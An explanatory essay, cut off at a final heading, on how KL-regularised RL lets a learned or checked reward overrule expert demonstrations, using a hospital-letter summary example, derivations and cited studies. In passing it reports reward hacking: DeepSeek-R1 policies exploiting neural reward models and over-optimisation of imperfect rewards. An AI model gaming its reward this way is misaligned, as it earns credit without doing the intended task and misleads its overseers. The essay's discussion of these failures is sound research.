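# When learned preferences should overrule expert demonstrations

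## How a reward comes to outweigh an expert's example

Developers can train AI systems on expert demonstrations or learned preferences, and they train many large language models on both, usually starting with demonstrations. A demonstration is an example of the task done by a person or a stronger model, which the system learns to copy. To train on learned preferences, judges first compare finished attempts and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The two signals often conflict, and one then has to take precedence.

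Strictly, only a model of people's comparisons counts as a learned preference. Developers also train on rewards they specify in advance, such as the result of a game or a suite of software tests. They use much the same training methods for all of these, but the reasons for trusting them differ.

A hospital sends a patient a two-page letter, and an experienced clerk summarises it: "Your appointment has moved to 14 May at 9.30. Bring your medication list." Another possible summary gives the same facts and adds the hospital's apology and the number to ring if the date doesn't suit. Which should a summarising system produce?

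Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) favours the clerk's version. Developers collect a few thousand letters with the clerks' summaries and adjust the model so that, at each point, it gives a higher probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) the clerk wrote. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the model picks up the format, the phrasing and the general shape of a good answer. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given letter.

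Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the SFT objective doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. It penalises a model for leaning towards "15 May" where the clerk wrote "14 May", and also for leaning towards "rescheduled" where the clerk wrote "moved", though only the wrong date matters to the patient. SFT also pushes the model towards every summary in the collection, including the ones a clerk wrote in a hurry.

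### From comparisons to a reward

People can show what matters to them by comparing options, without having to write it down. Stiennon and colleagues worked with Reddit posts, whose writers had often added short summaries. They fine-tuned a model on those summaries, then showed hired judges a post with two candidate summaries and asked which was better. They released 64,832 such comparisons. They used these to train a reward model, which is the fine-tuned model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number for a given post and summary.

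To turn "this one is better" into a number, they and most others use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

probability that response 1 beats response 2 = σ(r1 − r2)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a coin flip. If judges prefer the longer hospital summary 62% of the time, the gap that fits is log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. (Logs here are natural logs.) Training the reward model means adjusting it until the gaps it produces make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible.

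Only differences between rewards are meaningful. Adding 10 to the score of every summary of the same letter leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

The gap records how often judges pick one response over the other, but Bradley-Terry treats that frequency as a margin of quality. A 62% share could come from judges who all find the two summaries nearly level and waver, or equally from 62 in 100 who firmly want the apology and the phone number and 38 who firmly don't. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, concede in a footnote that the assumption is not reasonable once developers pool data across raters, which is necessary at scale. Like nearly everyone else, Swamy and colleagues still use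 the assumption for most of their paper.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the practical difference as whether the model trains on its own text, as in RL, or on an expert's, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When the reward comes from human comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

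SFT normally comes first. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek called SFT followed by RL a widely adopted framework, but they trained one experimental model, R1-Zero, without any SFT because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would narrow what it explored. Later models have kept the usual order. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by four stages of RL, with checkable tasks such as mathematics before preference rewards. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company fine-tuned a set of specialist models and applied RL to each. It then returned to imitation, training a single model to match more than ten of these RL-trained specialists.

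The order of training affects whether the reward outweighs the clerks' examples. Training on the examples ends before RL with the reward begins, so the examples influence RL only through the model it starts from.

### When the alternative overtakes

Developers rarely let RL chase a reward freely. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model, as a reference policy, and they charge the new policy for moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the standard objective. Among all policies π, find the one that maximises

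E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the letter, y is a summary, and E is the average over summaries that the policy writes. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own summaries. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores have some basis.

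This objective has an exact solution. An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Fix one letter and treat the probability of each summary as an unknown, with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) is zero:

r(x,y) − β · [log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + 1] + λ = 0

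The terms β and λ are the same for every summary of the letter, so they affect only the overall scaling. Solving for π leaves

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The trained policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. The coefficient β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference policy.

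Now compare two particular summaries, the clerk's e and the alternative a. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the scaling:

π*(a|x)/π*(e|x) = [π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(e|x)] · exp((r_a − r_e)/β)

The alternative comes out ahead when this ratio exceeds 1, which happens when

r_a − r_e > β · log(π_ref(e|x)/π_ref(a|x))

For a reward to outweigh an expert's example, the reward gap must exceed β times the log of the expert's head start. No other property of the two responses matters. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation and points out a less comfortable consequence, which is that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

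In the hospital letter example, if the clerk's summary has probability 0.60 after SFT and the alternative has 0.10, the odds favor the clerk's summary by 6 to 1. No single wording of a real summary would have a probability near 0.60, so each figure stands for a family of near-identical summaries with the same reward, for which the formula still works. The judges' 62% preference for the alternative gives a reward gap of about 0.5. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor is e^5, about 148, which shifts the odds to about 25 to 1 in favor of the alternative. At β = 0.5, the factor is e, about 2.7, and the clerk's summary stays ahead by about 2.2 to 1.

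| β | Share of judges needed for a tie | Odds after training if 62% prefer the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 3.6 to 1 for the clerk |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2.2 to 1 for the clerk |
| 0.28 | 62% | about even |
| 0.1 | 54.5% | 25 to 1 for the alternative |
| 0.05 | 52% | about 3,700 to 1 for the alternative |

The letter, the clerk and the judges are the same in every row. Whoever picked β had therefore partly decided whether the clerk or the judges should win, possibly while thinking only about training stability. Korbak and colleagues admit that their theory offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

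If the two summaries had started out equally likely, β = 1 would reproduce the judges' 62 to 38 split, and any lower value would exaggerate the majority's preference. At β = 0.1, the 38% who sided with the clerk would almost never see the kind of summary they wanted, even though they may have had good reasons for wanting it.

Real settings can be even lower. The DeepSeek-R1 team set their KL coefficient, β, to 0.001. Under the formula above, a 50.04% preference would then beat a 6 to 1 head start. This figure is only approximate for DeepSeek-R1 because its algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same question. The team also replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, which further weakens the influence of the original examples. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an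 asymptotic argument that solving the problem k times, with a fresh reference each time, is like dividing β by k. How much protection the demonstrations had therefore depends on the reset schedule as well as the stated β.

The formula describes the best policy for the objective, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, nobody computes that policy by listing every response. Training approximates it from samples, and developers often stop early. A summary that the reference policy almost never writes may therefore never be sampled and rewarded, however good it is, and one with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the judges think. The penalty also limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes. It therefore does not guarantee against over-optimisation, where training keeps raising the score from an imperfect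 reward after that score has stopped tracking quality.

Some developers skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that rearranges the solution so that the comparisons train the policy directly. DPO has the same objective and the same β, so the overtaking condition applies there too.

### What "overrule" can mean

People use the word "overrule" for three different events, and arguments about it go wrong when they slide from one to another.

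A demonstrated response can lose probability in training, which is the mildest outcome and a very common one. Rafailov and colleagues' equations imply that a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β · log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. This threshold is a sort of average reward, weighted towards high-scoring responses. Suppose the remaining 0.30 of probability in the hospital example belongs to summaries that judges rate equal to the clerk's. At β = 0.5, the clerk's summary falls from 0.60 to 0.51 and the alternative rises from 0.10 to 0.23, so the clerk's is still the most likely by a wide margin. At β = 0.1, the clerk's summary falls to 0.04 and the alternative rises to 0.94.

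A departure is a case where the reward-trained policy favours a response that the demonstrations would not. How visible it is depends on how the developers draw responses from the policy. If they always take the most likely summary, patients notice nothing while the probability of the clerk's version falls from 0.60 to 0.51, then get the alternative once it becomes more likely. If they sample in proportion to probability, the alternative appears in about a quarter of letters well before it becomes the most likely summary. Departures also happen on letters that no clerk summarised, and the only way to find those is to ask a clerk how they would summarise the letter.

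Developers can also accept the difference over the experts' objections. The clerks complain that patients skim and will miss the date when the new summaries open with an apology. The developers ship the system anyway. The overtaking condition explains why the policy changed, but no equation settles whether to keep the change, so someone still has to justify it. A team that never shows the clerks the outputs makes the same decision by default.

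### Three places a reward can come from

In the formula, r is just a number, so the reweighting is the same whether r comes from the final score of a board game, a program that checks an answer, or a model of what judges like. These sources provide evidence of very different things.

The rules of a game define winning, and the player is trying to win. A program that beats the experts with a move they would have rejected has succeeded by the experts' own standard.

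A verifier is a program that checks an answer, such as a test suite, an answer key or a proof checker. It is usually right about what it checks, but that may be less than what people wanted. A test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and a final number can match the answer key even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

A reward model can fail twice over. It may mispredict what judges would pick, and the judges may pick badly, for instance by rewarding flattery over accuracy. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the point bluntly in August 2024, in remarks that Simon Willison quoted: a reward model is "just a vibe check", a stand-in for what looks good to people. His illustration, as The Decoder reported it, was AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by training on the results of games. Imagine that its makers had instead asked people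 to compare board positions, perhaps 100,000 times, trained a reward model on the answers and optimised for that. Karpathy expected trouble, because the impression a position makes on people can mislead. The same program, trained in much the same way, would have had a far weaker claim to overrule a Go professional. (He added that nobody had yet convincingly shown large-scale RL with real rewards on language models in open-ended domains. For tasks with checkable answers, DeepSeek-R1 and its successors soon supplied it.)

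Under the overtaking condition, a pass-or-fail check overturns the expert only where the expert fails it. Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the expert's solution and the alternative both pass, the reward gap is zero, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reference odds between them do not change at any β, so the expert keeps the head start. If the expert's solution fails and the alternative passes, the gap is 1, which at β = 0.1 overcomes a head start of about 22,000 to 1. A reward model, however, almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, and at low β a faint and possibly accidental preference is enough to overturn the expert. For this reason alone, I would hold departures from the expert to a stricter standard under a preference reward than under a check.

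Some developers avoid learned reward models when they can check answers directly. The DeepSeek-R1 team used rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic, and would not use neural reward models there because they had seen policies learn to exploit them. They had no such check for general helpfulness, so they trained a reward model. But they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that training used only checks because every prompt had an unambiguous test of correctness, so there was no need for a reward model whose noise might drown out the signal.

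Much current training falls between a check and a preference. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that production systems increasingly use rubrics, written criteria that a judging model applies to each response. A rubric for the hospital letter might require the date, the time, what to bring and a courteous tone. The first three requirements are close to checks, while tone is a matter of taste. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models on hard-to-check tasks with a judge that scores responses using rubrics, and the judge is the same network as the policy being trained. DeepSeek reports highly robust scoring with this method from only a small set of human annotations. Because one network does both jobs, a misunderstanding of the letter could affect both the summary and its score, and a clerk who reads the letter and the summary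 might be the only person able to notice.

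## Comparing what the examples teach with what the judges can tell

The clerks' summaries became training examples because clerks wrote them. Nobody checked whether the summaries were good, and someone should do that before arguing about whether a reward may overrule them.

The usual check is a blind comparison using letters the model never trained on. For each letter, a judge who knows the job and wrote neither summary sees the clerk's and the model's side by side, in random order and identical formatting, then picks the better one and gives a reason. If the model's summary wins in 55% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the clerk and the model could be equally good. A second judge should also compare some of the pairs. If the two judges agree only 60% of the time, the result mostly reflects taste.

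OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) applies this method to paid work. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied pieces of work such as legal briefs and nursing care plans, and others in the same occupation compared each with a model's attempt without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. Counting ties as wins overstates how well the model did. If a model wins 30% of comparisons and ties 18%, its won-or-tied rate is 48%, but splitting the ties evenly gives 39%, which is the share to use in the Bradley-Terry formula.

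HealthBench, also from OpenAI, marks answers one at a time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 medical conversations with some 48,000 marking criteria. GPT-4.1 does the marking, and it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. OpenAI also had doctors write replies, some from scratch and some by editing a model's reply. With models from September 2024, the unaided doctors scored lowest, and doctors' edits improved on the model's replies. With models from April 2025, editing no longer helped.

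Having doctors edit a reply is a more informative test than having them write one from scratch, because a doctor who only has to fix a reply can't lose marks by being brief or getting tired of typing. When the edits stop raising the score, the scores alone can't show whether the doctors can no longer see what is wrong or their changes earn no credit under the criteria.

Models have improved since then. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 67.2% on HealthBench, against 59.8% for o3, one of the April 2025 models. A harder version for professional use followed in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on this version, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the doctors at 43.8, and Grok 4.2 scored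 36.1. About a third of the conversations came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which if anything biases the test against the models.

On these numbers, training GPT-5.4 to copy the doctors' replies would make it worse at this test. The finding is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI concedes that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to patients, so the test measured them on a task outside their usual work, whereas the hospital clerk summarises letters all day. Marking by criteria also favours long replies, which have more chances to meet one. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, treats the length-adjusted score as the one to compare for the professional version. GPT-4.1 also marked its own replies along with everyone else's.

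Expert demonstrations can also be wrong. Suppose a clerk misreads a letter and writes 15 May, and the model correctly writes 14 May. Scoring against demonstrations counts every such case as the model's error, so disagreements should go to someone who sees both answers without knowing which is the expert's.

### What copying loses and what it keeps

Suppose the clerks leave the medication list out of a fifth of their summaries. A model that copies them faithfully and samples in proportion to probability will also leave it out about a fifth of the time, so its summaries will on average be as good as the clerks'.

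Always taking the most likely summary can do better. If each clerk has a different bad habit, each habit is in the minority, and the most likely summary avoids them all, much as a majority vote would. This stops working when the clerks share a habit, and clerks trained by the same supervisor probably share several.

Stiennon and colleagues criticize SFT for treating a wrong date like a harmless synonym. A related problem is that the loss depends only on the probability of the summary the clerk wrote, not on where the rest of the probability goes. Two models can therefore fit the examples equally well even if one puts the rest on good summaries and the other puts it on bad ones.

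Errors can also compound. During SFT the model continues text that a clerk wrote, but in use it continues its own. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being a slip, meaning something no clerk would write. A 100-token summary then has about a 37% chance of containing no slips, and after a slip the model has no examples of how to continue. In the worst case, everything after the first slip is lost, and as long as slips are rare, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the expected damage. The usual argument is that RL teaches the model to recover from slips, because it trains on the model's own text, including the slips.

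Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument carries over to language models, which normally can't delete what they have written. If a model writes the wrong date in a summary, getting the medication list right doesn't correct the date. The argument is better suited to an agent working through a long task, which can undo a wrong edit to a file.

So far this favours the judges. But demonstrations also carry information that ratings miss. Suppose the hospital sends its summaries as text messages, which appear on locked phones. The clerks never name the clinic, because "oncology" on a phone lying on the kitchen table would tell the family something the patient may not have told them. Nobody ever wrote this rule down. In 3,000 examples no clinic appears, and SFT picks up the omission anyway. (If clerks named the clinic even once in 1,000 summaries, 3,000 examples would contain a case with 95%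 probability.)

A judge who compares summaries on a laptop and knows nothing about locked phones will reasonably prefer a summary that names the clinic to one that doesn't, because it is more informative. If neither summary names the clinic, the comparison provides no information about the rule. A thousand more comparisons from the same judges won't help, and may make the reward model more confident in the wrong preference.

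In the examples, a habit looks the same as a rule. The clerks never include an apology from the hospital, for instance. They may leave it out because an apology once caused legal trouble, or because they are short of time. Counting letters can't distinguish between these explanations, but asking a clerk could, and it takes only a minute.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The usual argument for letting judges overrule experts is that judging is easier than demonstrating. Checking a finished sudoku takes less skill than solving one, and a patient who couldn't write a good summary may still recognise one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

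Swamy and colleagues used it to explain why the longer of two training methods tends to work better in practice, when in theory it shouldn't. Given a set of comparisons, developers can train the policy on them directly, as DPO does, or take the longer route of fitting a reward model first and then training the policy against it.

The theory is short enough to follow in full. Write y⁺ for the summary a judge preferred and y⁻ for the rejected one. Leaving the reference policy aside for a moment, the direct route picks the policy π that maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of

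log σ(log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x))

The longer route first picks the reward r that maximises the sum of

log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

and then finds the best policy for that reward. Swamy and colleagues replace the KL penalty here with a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading probability widely, with a weight of 1. The best policy is then

π*(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x,y))

which is the reweighting formula from before with a flat reference policy. Now suppose that the available rewards are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies. The two fitting problems become the same problem. If the direct route picks a policy π̂, the longer route picks the reward log π̂, and taking the exponential gives π̂ back. Both routes end in the same place.

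The proof assumes perfect optimisation and matching sets of policies and rewards. Swamy and colleagues extend it to include a reference policy, with some further assumptions. There is also a more general reason to expect the same result. The reward model is built from the comparisons, so it can lose information from them but can't add any. New summaries written by the policy don't add human opinions either, because the reward model supplies all the scores.

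They then compared the two routes on summarising Reddit posts, using the Pythia family of language models. Both routes started from the same SFT model and used the same comparisons, optimiser (DPO) and settings. For the reward-model route, they drew 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the top and bottom ones as a new pair. This route did better by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of it even improved a policy that had already trained directly on the same comparisons, with no new human data.

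The obvious explanations did badly.

| Why the longer route might win | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It gets more training | Same number of training steps for both | It still won |
| It stays closer to the reference policy | Same penalty for both | It still won |
| Extra samples make good policies easier to find | Nearly three times as many posts to write samples for | Almost no further gain |
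| Reward models make better use of varied comparisons | Comparisons drawn only from the SFT model's summaries | The reward model still improved the directly trained policy |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar summaries | Each model picks the best of N samples | They did cope better, but were also more accurate on familiar ones |

The last row doesn't explain why a reward model should be more accurate on familiar summaries when it starts from the same network and sees the same data.

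Swamy and colleagues answer that a standard for good summaries is simpler than the skill of writing them. Large networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones, so a reward model can learn a simple standard from fairly few comparisons. RL then searches only the policies that do well by some simple standard, whereas training the policy directly on the comparisons searches all policies. With unlimited comparisons the advantage should disappear, because the data would determine the right policy everywhere.

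Their supporting evidence is indirect. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as a full-sized one, which suggests that the standard is simple. They also predicted that the advantage would shrink in two cases. The first was two-word summaries, which are hardly harder to write than to judge, and the advantage fell to about 1 point. The second was summaries scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the same order. A judge using ROUGE-L needs to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out, so there should be little advantage, and the longer route gained nothing.

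This result is limited as an argument against the clerks for two reasons. Swamy and colleagues studied one kind of task and one family of models, and they present their answer as the one with the least evidence against it. Also, both methods in their main experiment used comparisons, so the results give a good reason to build a reward model once you have comparisons, but they don't compare judges with demonstrations. A reward model that learns the judges' standard efficiently will do so even if that standard is bad.

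A team can measure how well its judges tell good from bad on its own task. For example, it can change 14 May to 15 May in a good summary and count how often judges who have the letter in front of them notice. If they catch the planted error 60% of the time in a two-way choice, where guessing would score 50%, they are too unreliable to overrule a clerk about dates, though they might still be excellent judges of tone.

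### What the gap doesn't explain

A DPO-trained policy can also serve as a reward model. Its implied reward for a response is β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so a response scores higher the more training has raised its probability relative to the reference model. These implicit reward models tend to rank responses less accurately than ordinary ones with a separate scoring layer. The generation-verification gap suggests this is because an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them.

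Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can learn to rank correct responses above incorrect ones without becoming likely to generate a correct one. The implied reward depends on the factor by which a response's probability has changed, so the reward can rise while the response remains very unlikely. For correct responses to outscore incorrect ones by a margin δ, their total probability needs to grow by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ equals β. A model that initially found a correct answer once in a billion attempts could then rank every pair correctly while finding one only 2.7 times in a billion.

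They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained an implicit reward model, starting from a Pythia model with a billion parameters. On new networks, it told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but it produced no valid routes when used as a generator.

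This result undermines the explanation that implicit reward models judge badly because they must also learn to generate. Swamy and colleagues rely on a similar explanation when they attribute these models' lower accuracy to having to learn a more complex object. The result doesn't challenge the existence of a generation-verification gap, which the Hamiltonian task clearly shows, since the model could judge routes but couldn't find them. It also doesn't challenge the finding that the reward-model approach produced better summaries.

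Razin and colleagues instead blame reliance on surface wording. When an implicit model learns that a response is good, it largely raises the score of those particular tokens, and a paraphrase's score may stay the same or even fall. In their tests, implicit models did worse than ordinary ones when responses were paraphrased or translated. They did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code, which is evidence against the claim that they are simply worse at generalising.

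This account may also fit the two tests that Swamy and colleagues designed for their own. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L rewards matching words, so attachment to particular tokens would do little harm in either test. To separate the two accounts, one could train both kinds of reward model on many paraphrases of each summary. The difference between the models should shrink if wording is the problem and mostly remain if complexity is.

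### Learning the standard from the examples

A learner could get a standard from the clerks' summaries as well as from the judges. If the summaries are always acceptable, they are evidence about what "acceptable" means, and the learner could try to infer that instead of copying the clerks' choices.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, worked out when this is possible. They assume the true standard is on a limited list of candidates, but assume nothing about how the expert chooses among acceptable answers. Under those conditions, the principle behind SFT, making the examples as probable as possible, can fail.

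Their example can be adapted to the hospital. A strict rule accepts only "14 May" as a way to write the date, while a lenient rule also accepts "14/5". The strict rule is the true one, and every clerk follows it. Both rules fit every example, so a learner can reproduce all the examples perfectly and still write "14/5" on a new letter. More examples don't help, because none of them can contradict the lenient rule. A real network would very likely keep writing "14 May", as in the examples, but fitting them perfectly doesn't guarantee that it will.

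Their alternative gives each candidate rule a weight, starting with equal weights, and answers each question as follows:

1. Give the answer that has the most total weight behind it, counting every rule that would accept it.
2. Look at the expert's answer, and drop every rule that would reject it.
3. Among the rules that remain, double the weight of any that would have rejected the learner's own answer.

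The third step works even though nobody tells the learner whether its answer was right, because the total weight never grows. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so doubling adds at most as much weight as dropping removes. The true rule is never dropped, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a real mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total, and that total equals the number of rules. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it faces.

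Joshi and colleagues guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the expert, not that it will do better. A model that has inferred the standard can justifiably phrase things differently from the clerk, but this is no reason to think its version is better.

Some standards can't be learned this way at all. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) compared learning from demonstrations with learning from yes-or-no checks of the learner's own proposals. In their simplest hard case, put in hospital terms, a summary can be written in a plain style or in one of two house styles, A and B. Under one possible standard, the plain style is acceptable for every letter, and so is one of the house styles, but which one depends on the letter in a way the learner doesn't know. Under the other, the plain style is never acceptable and both house styles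 always are.

The clerks happen never to use the plain style, so the learner sees only summaries in styles A and B. However many it sees, it can't determine whether the plain style is acceptable, because the examples are consistent with either answer. It can find out by asking a judge whether a plain summary would do. If so, the learner should write plain summaries from then on; if not, it should use either house style.

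Even when demonstrations are enough, a learner can need a great many of them. Hanneke and colleagues show that if each question has up to ℓ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, where ε is the tolerated error rate. With three correct answers, halving the error rate can take eight times as many demonstrations. If the learner instead proposes answers and has them checked, halving the error rate in the same cases takes only about twice as many checks. These are worst cases, and real summaries are easier to learn. Still, a team that has 3,000 examples and one free afternoon with a clerk should probably show her the model's summaries and ask whether each is acceptable, instead of having her write fifty more.

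Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, accept the diagnosis from Joshi and colleagues but want to keep imitation. They object that the weighting method is generally intractable. This is true when the standards are the settings of a large network, because there are too many to keep a weight for each. They propose a small change to SFT instead.

Their own example shows what the change is for. Answers 1 and 2 are both right, answer 3 is wrong, and the expert picks 1 or 2 by tossing a coin. Suppose there is also a huge collection of other policies. For each question, each of these policies assigns probability 5/8 to one right answer, chosen in advance, 1/8 to the other right answer and 1/4 to the wrong one. If no question repeats, one of these policies will, by chance, favor the expert's answer to every training question. SFT selects that policy over the expert's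 own because it gives each training answer probability 5/8 rather than 1/2, even though it is wrong a quarter of the time.

The remedy is to add a penalty on entropy, weighted by a number λ, so that the model puts less probability on answers no expert gave. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model went from 49.1% correct with ordinary SFT to 58.2% at the highest penalty tested. On MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, it went from 52.7% to 57.1% at λ = 1, then fell to 53.8% at λ = 6. A larger model gained about 5 points on harder competition problems. Most of the gain disappeared when training used only final answers without worked solutions, as expected if the benefit comes from having several routes to a correct answer.

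These models are small, and nobody judged or checked their outputs during training. A team that reports a reward beating imitation should therefore specify which imitation method it compared against, because some of the margin may come from a flaw in plain SFT that a one-line change would fix.

The penalty assumes that every demonstration is correct. If a fifth of them leave out the medication list, sharpening the model may reinforce that omission. The penalty also reduces variety, which is harmless when any correct answer will do but a problem when 38% of readers wanted the other kind of summary.

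### One reward from both kinds of evidence

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) point out in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that when training uses demonstrations first and preferences second, information found only in the demonstrations may be forgotten or never used. Their method, LEOPARD, fits a single reward to both kinds of evidence at once throughout training.

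It does this by turning everything into statements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. A comparison already has that form. A demonstration becomes the statement that the expert's behaviour is better than whatever the system being trained currently does. If the expert's behaviour is d and the system's attempts are a₁, a₂ and so on, the probability of the expert coming out on top is

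exp(c·R(d)) / [exp(c·R(d)) + exp(c·R(a₁)) + exp(c·R(a₂)) + …]

where R is the reward and c says how reliable this source of evidence is. With a single attempt and c = 1, it's the Bradley-Terry model again. Examples of what not to do can go in as well, ranked below the system's attempts.

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged cheetah run. On all four, it beat both the usual method of learning from demonstrations first and then preferences, and an earlier method for combining them. LEOPARD had an advantage, though, because it could use rankings of the demonstrations and the other methods could not. On two of the tasks, it did best when it learned from good demonstrations alone rather than from combined evidence.

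All the feedback was synthetic. The demonstrations came from a system trained on the true reward, and the simulated judges chose according to the same reward with some noise. The two sources could never disagree about what was good, so the experiments didn't test the situation in which someone has to decide between them. Brown and colleagues suggest that the method would suit language models but didn't try it on one.

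The hospital's difficulty is the assumption that an expert's demonstration is better than the system's behaviour, now and in future. Suppose 62 of 100 judges prefer the longer summary, and the team then adds 50 of the clerks' short summaries, counting each as one win over the longer kind. The longer summary now has 62 wins out of 150, or 41%, and the reward gap shifts from about 0.5 in its favour to about 0.35 against it. The result reversed because the team counted each example as a vote, even though no judge changed their mind.

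That may be the right decision. If the examples encode the rule about clinic names, they are worth more than fifty votes. But on HealthBench Professional, where GPT-5.4 outscored the doctors, counting each doctor's reply as a win would train the reward on claims that contradict the benchmark's own scores. A team that wants to combine the two kinds of evidence should therefore run the blind comparison first and use its results to set the reliability c.

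### Does human data set a ceiling?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems need to learn from more than human examples and judgments. They say that imitating people can't take a system beyond what people already know, and that good human data is running out. They add that if people rate an action before seeing its consequences, the system can't discover ideas that the raters fail to appreciate. They propose that systems learn from the results of their actions, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go from its own games, without human examples.

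For demonstrations, the argument is roughly right but too simple. Joshi and colleagues guarantee performance only up to the expert's level. But a model that takes the most common choice of many clerks can beat every one of them by avoiding their individual mistakes. The gains from the entropy penalty also suggest that ordinary imitation often performs well below the best its examples allow.

The limit on what people can judge is different from the limit on what they can demonstrate, and often higher. On HealthBench, models outscored doctors on criteria that doctors had written. The generation-verification gap would lead you to expect this, because people can describe and recognise a better reply than they would write on an ordinary day. Similarly, a clerk who misread a date in a letter may spot her mistake if she rechecks the letter after seeing a different date in the model's summary. Training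 the model to match her own summary would have penalised the correct date.

Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest where judging is as hard as doing, or where the judges can only guess at consequences. A judge who prefers the summary with the apology is guessing that it helps the patient. The hospital could test this by sending each version to half its patients and counting how many arrive on 14 May with the medication list. I'd trust that count over both the clerk and the judges on whether the apology distracts people from the date. But it wouldn't reveal the privacy problem of showing the clinic's name on a locked phone, because a patient whose family has read it there still turns up on time.

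## Games, where the rules decide who is right

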